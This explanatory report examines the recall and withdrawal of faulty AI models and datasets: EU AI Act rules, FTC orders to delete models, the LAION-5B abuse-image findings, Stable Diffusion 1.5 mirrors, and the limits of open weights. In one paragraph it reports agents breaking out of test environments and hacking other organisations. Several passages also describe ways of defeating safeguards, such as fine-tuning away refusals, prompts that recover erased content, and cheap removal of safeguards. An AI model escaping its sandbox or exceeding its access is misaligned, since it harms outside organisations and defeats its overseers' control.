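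This repair was possible because the hospitals knew who was on the list and had kept old test results, and anyone could redo the calculation in seconds. The network also gave the work to the hospitals, so patients didn't have to discover the error themselves and ask for a correction. A provider could do something similar with a hosted model, but only if it had saved users' questions. It could then put them to the corrected version and compare the answers.

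The repair still missed patients who had no old test result to show when they would have qualified. Extra waiting time also couldn't help patients who had died on the list, or who had never joined it because the formula made their kidneys look healthier than they were. The number of available kidneys didn't increase, so each patient who moved up the list moved ahead of someone else.

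## Can a released model or dataset be recalled?

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can reliably recall a model or dataset that people have downloaded. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask for the recall of a *general-purpose* model (one that can do many kinds of task), though it does not appear to have done so. American regulators have made a few companies delete models built on wrongly obtained data, but neither they nor the Commission can reach everyone who holds a copy.

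### Withdrawal and recall in European law

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it (*Article 3*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A withdrawal is any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from being supplied. A recall is any measure meant to disable a system, take it out of service or get it back from its deployers, the people and organisations that use it in their work.

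Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants. Taking the program off sale is a withdrawal, and employers who already have it can keep using it. Asking those employers to stop, or disabling their copies, is a recall. Both definitions depend on what the measure aims to do, so the company could write to 200 employers, persuade only ten to stop, and still have carried out a recall in the legal sense.

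The European Commission's *Article 20* requires providers of *high-risk* systems to immediately bring a system into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, if they have reason to think it breaks the Act. High-risk systems include many used in hiring or lending, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. Providers must also tell their distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

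So Article 20 covers the fix and the notice, but it doesn't require the provider to find people the faulty system has already assessed. An applicant the hiring program wrongly rejected might never hear about the fault.

Article 20 also doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as hiring programs, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight EU countries had told the Commission which office would be its point of contact, a step due in August 2025, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

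Even after those dates, the rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new units of the same model, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption could discourage repairs, because a provider that redesigns an old system to remove a fault may become subject to all the high-risk rules. A small fix probably wouldn't count as a significant change, so this mainly affects faults that need a major redesign.

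The 2026 amendments also added a duty that could help corrections reach derivatives. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes". This duty has the same late start as Article 20. It doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, and many providers will probably put that in their terms.

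### What the Commission can ask of model providers

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to meet its legal obligations, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can hold talks with the provider first. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding.

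A provider that refuses a request to recall a model under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 93 applies to models, but the Act defines recall for AI systems. For a hosted model, a recall would presumably mean switching it off. For an open-weight model, it could mean little more than asking everyone who has downloaded it to delete it, and the Act doesn't specify how hard the provider would have to try.

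These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and so far the Commission has used the mildest ones. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

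He was answering a question about incidents in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had misbehaved. That summer, agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In October the Commission asked the two companies for details. In early December it said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations may open in December or January. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, since it exempts research and both happened during testing.

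The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Paying for a missing update

A company that leaves a dangerous fault in place may also have to compensate the people the fault injures. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet decided a case under it.

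Manufacturers have long had a defence if a defect probably didn't exist when they first supplied the product. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from a lack of software updates needed to keep the product safe, provided supplying them was within the manufacturer's control.

Suppose a company launches an app in 2027 that calculates insulin doses correctly. In 2028 a new type of insulin comes on sale, and the app's model calculates the wrong dose for it. The company could send out an update but doesn't, and a patient is injured. The company can't escape liability by proving that the app was safe in 2027. If it had sent the update and the patient hadn't installed it, the company would probably not be liable, because installation was outside its control.

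The directive can make it expensive not to publish updates, though it doesn't require them, and it covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. The rejected job applicant can't claim under it, and neither can a business that loses money because a chatbot gave it a wrong figure.

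Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. But a company that builds that software into a product it sells is liable for the product's defects. A manufacturer that uses a free open-weight model therefore has a financial reason to watch for corrections to it, even though the model's developer may have no duty to send any.

### Orders to delete a model

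The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies destroy models because of how the companies had obtained or used people's data. The orders weren't designed to correct errors in the models, but they are the best evidence of what happens when a regulator tells a company to get rid of one.

The first well-known case to involve face recognition was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that Everalbum had switched on face recognition by default for most users after suggesting that it would ask them first. The company had also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. It had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition that it sold to other businesses.

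The settlement required Everalbum to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with the biometric information it had collected from the app's users. Everalbum therefore couldn't keep a model by showing that most of the training data was lawful. A model fine-tuned from one of those would presumably have to be deleted too, because its weights still depend on the users' faces. Distillation is a harder case, because a student model may never be trained on the original photos, and the order didn't mention it.

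The FTC used nearly the same definition in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. Its Kurbo app had collected personal information from children as young as eight without proper parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any model developed with the children's data.

Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The FTC could also demand further reports and records. The order didn't require an independent expert to search the company's computers. Such a search would have had limited value, because an inspector can confirm that a server no longer holds a file but can't prove that nobody has another copy. The threat of prosecution for lying gives companies a good reason to comply, but outsiders can't measure how often they do.

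These two orders dealt with what the companies themselves held. A 2023 order against the drugstore chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters and had repeatedly misidentified innocent customers, was much closer to a recall. Rite Aid had to delete the photos and any models derived from them, and instruct outside companies that had received the photos to do the same. This was feasible because Rite Aid had dealt with a limited number of companies and could find out who they were, whereas a developer that puts its weights on a public website has no list of who received them.

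### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion 1.5

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, released the dataset LAION-5B in 2022. Each of its 5.85 billion entries contained a caption and the web address of an image, but not the image itself. Developers downloaded the images to train image generators. If a website removed a picture, later users of the dataset couldn't download it from that address, but anyone who had already downloaded it still had a copy.

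In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the LAION-5B dataset linked to child sexual abuse images. Because researchers can't lawfully collect such images to inspect them, Thiel used safety scores supplied with the dataset to select likely entries, then had software compare the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

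LAION withdrew the dataset within days of learning about the findings. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed after child protection organisations had supplied lists of known abuse images and links. It suggested that others correct their own copies and derived datasets by comparing them with the new version and deleting anything missing from it. This is a practical way to pass on a correction because LAION doesn't need to know who has the data, but each holder has to hear about the new version and make the comparison, and LAION can't tell how many have done so.

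Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. The most widely used was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image generator trained on data from LAION-5B, which the company Runway released in October 2022. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where feasible, unless the models had safeguards.

Even retraining on the cleaned dataset might not have made the model safe. The 2,236 links were about one in 2.6 million of the original entries:

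5,850,000,000 ÷ 2,236 ≈ 2,600,000

Thiel thought the abuse images had probably influenced the model, but noted that a model can also combine what it has learned separately about children and about sexual activity. Removing the illegal images would leave that ability in place. A developer would have to filter out much more of the training data, such as all sexual images, or take other precautions.

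Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Runway's Hugging Face page for eight months after Thiel's report. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION announced the cleaned dataset. The Associated Press reported that Runway called the removal a planned retirement of research models it no longer actively maintained. Runway thus removed the model without telling people who had built on it that it was unsafe, like a journal taking down a paper without publishing a retraction notice.

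Programs could no longer fetch the model from Runway's page. But other people had the files, and a copy soon appeared on Hugging Face under an account named after the model. Its page describes the copy as a mirror of the retired version and says the account is not affiliated with Runway. A developer could fix a broken program by changing one name in the code. Thousands of derivatives also remained on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models.

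LAION's data also reached other models through a shared component. OpenCLIP is a family of open models trained to match pictures with text. Developers trained several of them on parts of LAION-5B, and Stable Diffusion 2 uses one to interpret the user's request. A company could filter its own training images carefully and still depend on a component trained on the withdrawn dataset. The component only interprets text, so it can't produce abuse images itself, but a search for models trained directly on LAION-5B would miss some that use such a component.

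### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Withdrawn datasets had survived in the same way before. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied nearly 1,000 papers citing three datasets of faces or people for *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). The creators of two of them had withdrawn them in 2019 after criticism over privacy:

- **MS-Celeb-1M**, from Microsoft, contained about 10 million photos of some 100,000 people, collected from the web without their consent.
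- **DukeMTMC** came from surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus and showed more than 2,000 people.

Both datasets continued to be used in published research after they were withdrawn. Copies were available on other websites, and people had made derived datasets by selecting, cleaning or relabelling the originals. Some of these had new names, so a researcher could use one without realising that its source had been withdrawn. Developers had also released models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and anyone could use these models without handling the photos.

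Restrictions on the original data were often lost when others reused it. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M, but some models trained on it came with licences that permitted commercial use. Owners of derivative models on Hugging Face also often drop the original model's terms.

Peng and colleagues also criticised how the creators had announced the withdrawals. Microsoft took down its website without a prominent explanation, so a researcher who found a broken link could reasonably think that the page had moved and look for the data elsewhere. She would have known why she shouldn't if Microsoft had posted a clear notice.

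In 2020 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset with racist and sexist labels, and asked people to delete their copies. CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 pictures selected from it years earlier, is still among the best-known teaching and test datasets in AI. Its continued use may be reasonable, because its categories are harmless ones such as ships and frogs, and people checked the labels. A derivative doesn't necessarily share the original's fault, but someone has to examine it to find out, as with a review that includes a retracted trial.

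Luccioni, Corry and colleagues examined several withdrawn datasets in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022) and found that they continued to circulate, often with little public explanation of what had happened. They proposed a central list of withdrawn datasets, with the reason and date for each, and recommended that conferences and journals check new papers against it, just as references can be checked against Retraction Watch's database. This would catch a paper that names the withdrawn dataset, but a derivative with a new name would also have to be on the list.

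None of this research measures how often withdrawn data stays in use. Academic use shows up in published papers, but a company that trains a private model on an old copy may never disclose it.

### Why nobody can switch off downloaded weights

Downloaded weights work even on a computer that has never been online. A developer could add an off switch to the program that runs the model, such as a check that requires approval from a server each time. But the user controls the computer, so she can delete the check or load the same weights into another program. The developer couldn't hide a switch in a safetensors file either, because that format can't contain executable code.

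A developer could keep more control by encrypting the weights so that they work only on special hardware with a key from its own server, and then refusing to renew the key. But users would no longer be free to inspect, copy and change the weights, so the model wouldn't be open-weight in the usual sense. Encryption also can't be applied to files that people already have.

European legislators have accepted part of this limit. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned supplying AI systems that foreseeably generate child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards and corrects reported misuse. In the preamble to the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council say that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, such as through open-source release. A provider presumably won't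 have to retrieve weights that it can't get back, but it may still have to stop distributing the faulty version, publish a safer one and warn users.

### Hosting sites, cloud companies and government buyers

Some organisations can make a faulty model harder to get or less attractive to use. Hosting sites have the most direct influence over new downloads. Hugging Face can remove a model, require people to request access, or put a warning on its page. Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows that removing one page isn't enough to stop downloads. A site can block uploads that exactly match the withdrawn file, but changing a single weight gets around this check. Identifying fine-tuned derivatives would require another detection method or an honest tag naming the base model.

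Cloud companies offer catalogues of ready-to-use open-weight models, and they can remove or replace a faulty one for every customer at once. They have less control when a customer rents a machine and installs a model herself, because they usually don't inspect what runs there. Customers with confidential data would object if they did.

A large buyer, such as a government, could use its contracts to require each supplier to list the models in its product, including the original base model and version, and to replace any faulty model by a deadline. Such a contract could cover copies that the model's developer doesn't know about, but only those in products the government buys.

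Such conditions are now under discussion in the United States because of Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published a report on American companies that use these models, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen are concerned about national security, but any recall would face the same practical difficulty, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

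News coverage of the report made removal sound slower than the report does. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report as warning that removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In the foreword, "years" and "billions" refer to earlier foreign technology. The main example is network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to replace. The chairmen write that replacing derivatives of an AI model "can take months of work", and that tracing them is far harder than locating a piece of equipment.

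A company that knows which models it uses could plausibly replace them in months, since it would have to choose and test a new model but wouldn't need to do any work on towers. The foreword cites no measurements for either estimate. Nationally, the time would depend mostly on how long companies took to discover that they had the models.

A company can use a model while having little contact with its developer. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American computers, and one of its assistants handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. If Alibaba found a serious error in Qwen, it might have no customer record identifying Airbnb as a user. Alibaba also couldn't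 shut down Airbnb's assistant, whether by mistake, for commercial reasons or on its government's orders.

### Repair without the maker

Independence from the developer is much of the case for open weights. Customers of a hosted model depend on its provider to acknowledge a fault, fix it and keep the service running. With an open-weight model, anyone with the skill and computing power can look for the cause of a fault and try to fix it, even if the developer has lost interest or doesn't consider the behaviour a fault.

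DeepSeek's R1 refused to answer many questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, or repeated official positions. DeepSeek was unlikely to change this. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the model further trained on about 40,000 prompts to answer such questions. Perplexity published the new weights, so anyone could use that version instead. Customers of a hosted model could not have made the same change without the provider's permission.

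Outsiders can also check whether a repair holds. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of Perplexity's model. It answered freely at full precision, but some of the censored answers came back when they ran a quantized copy. They could discover this only because the weights were public. Many people run quantized models, and they may believe they have the correction when they have lost part of it.

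In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues changed the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a close relative of version 1.5, so that it produced far less nudity. The method needed no new training images and was harder to disable than the original safety filter, which a user could turn off by editing the code. Pham, Marshall and colleagues soon showed that specially constructed prompts could recover much of what this and similar methods had erased.

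Open access helps people who want to remove safeguards as much as those who want to add them. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one powerful Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. A hosted model's provider can impose a correction on users who don't want it, which is an advantage when the correction is meant to stop the model from helping people do harm. For errors that users want fixed, such as a wrong drug dose, open weights let users act sooner, provided someone tells them about the errors.
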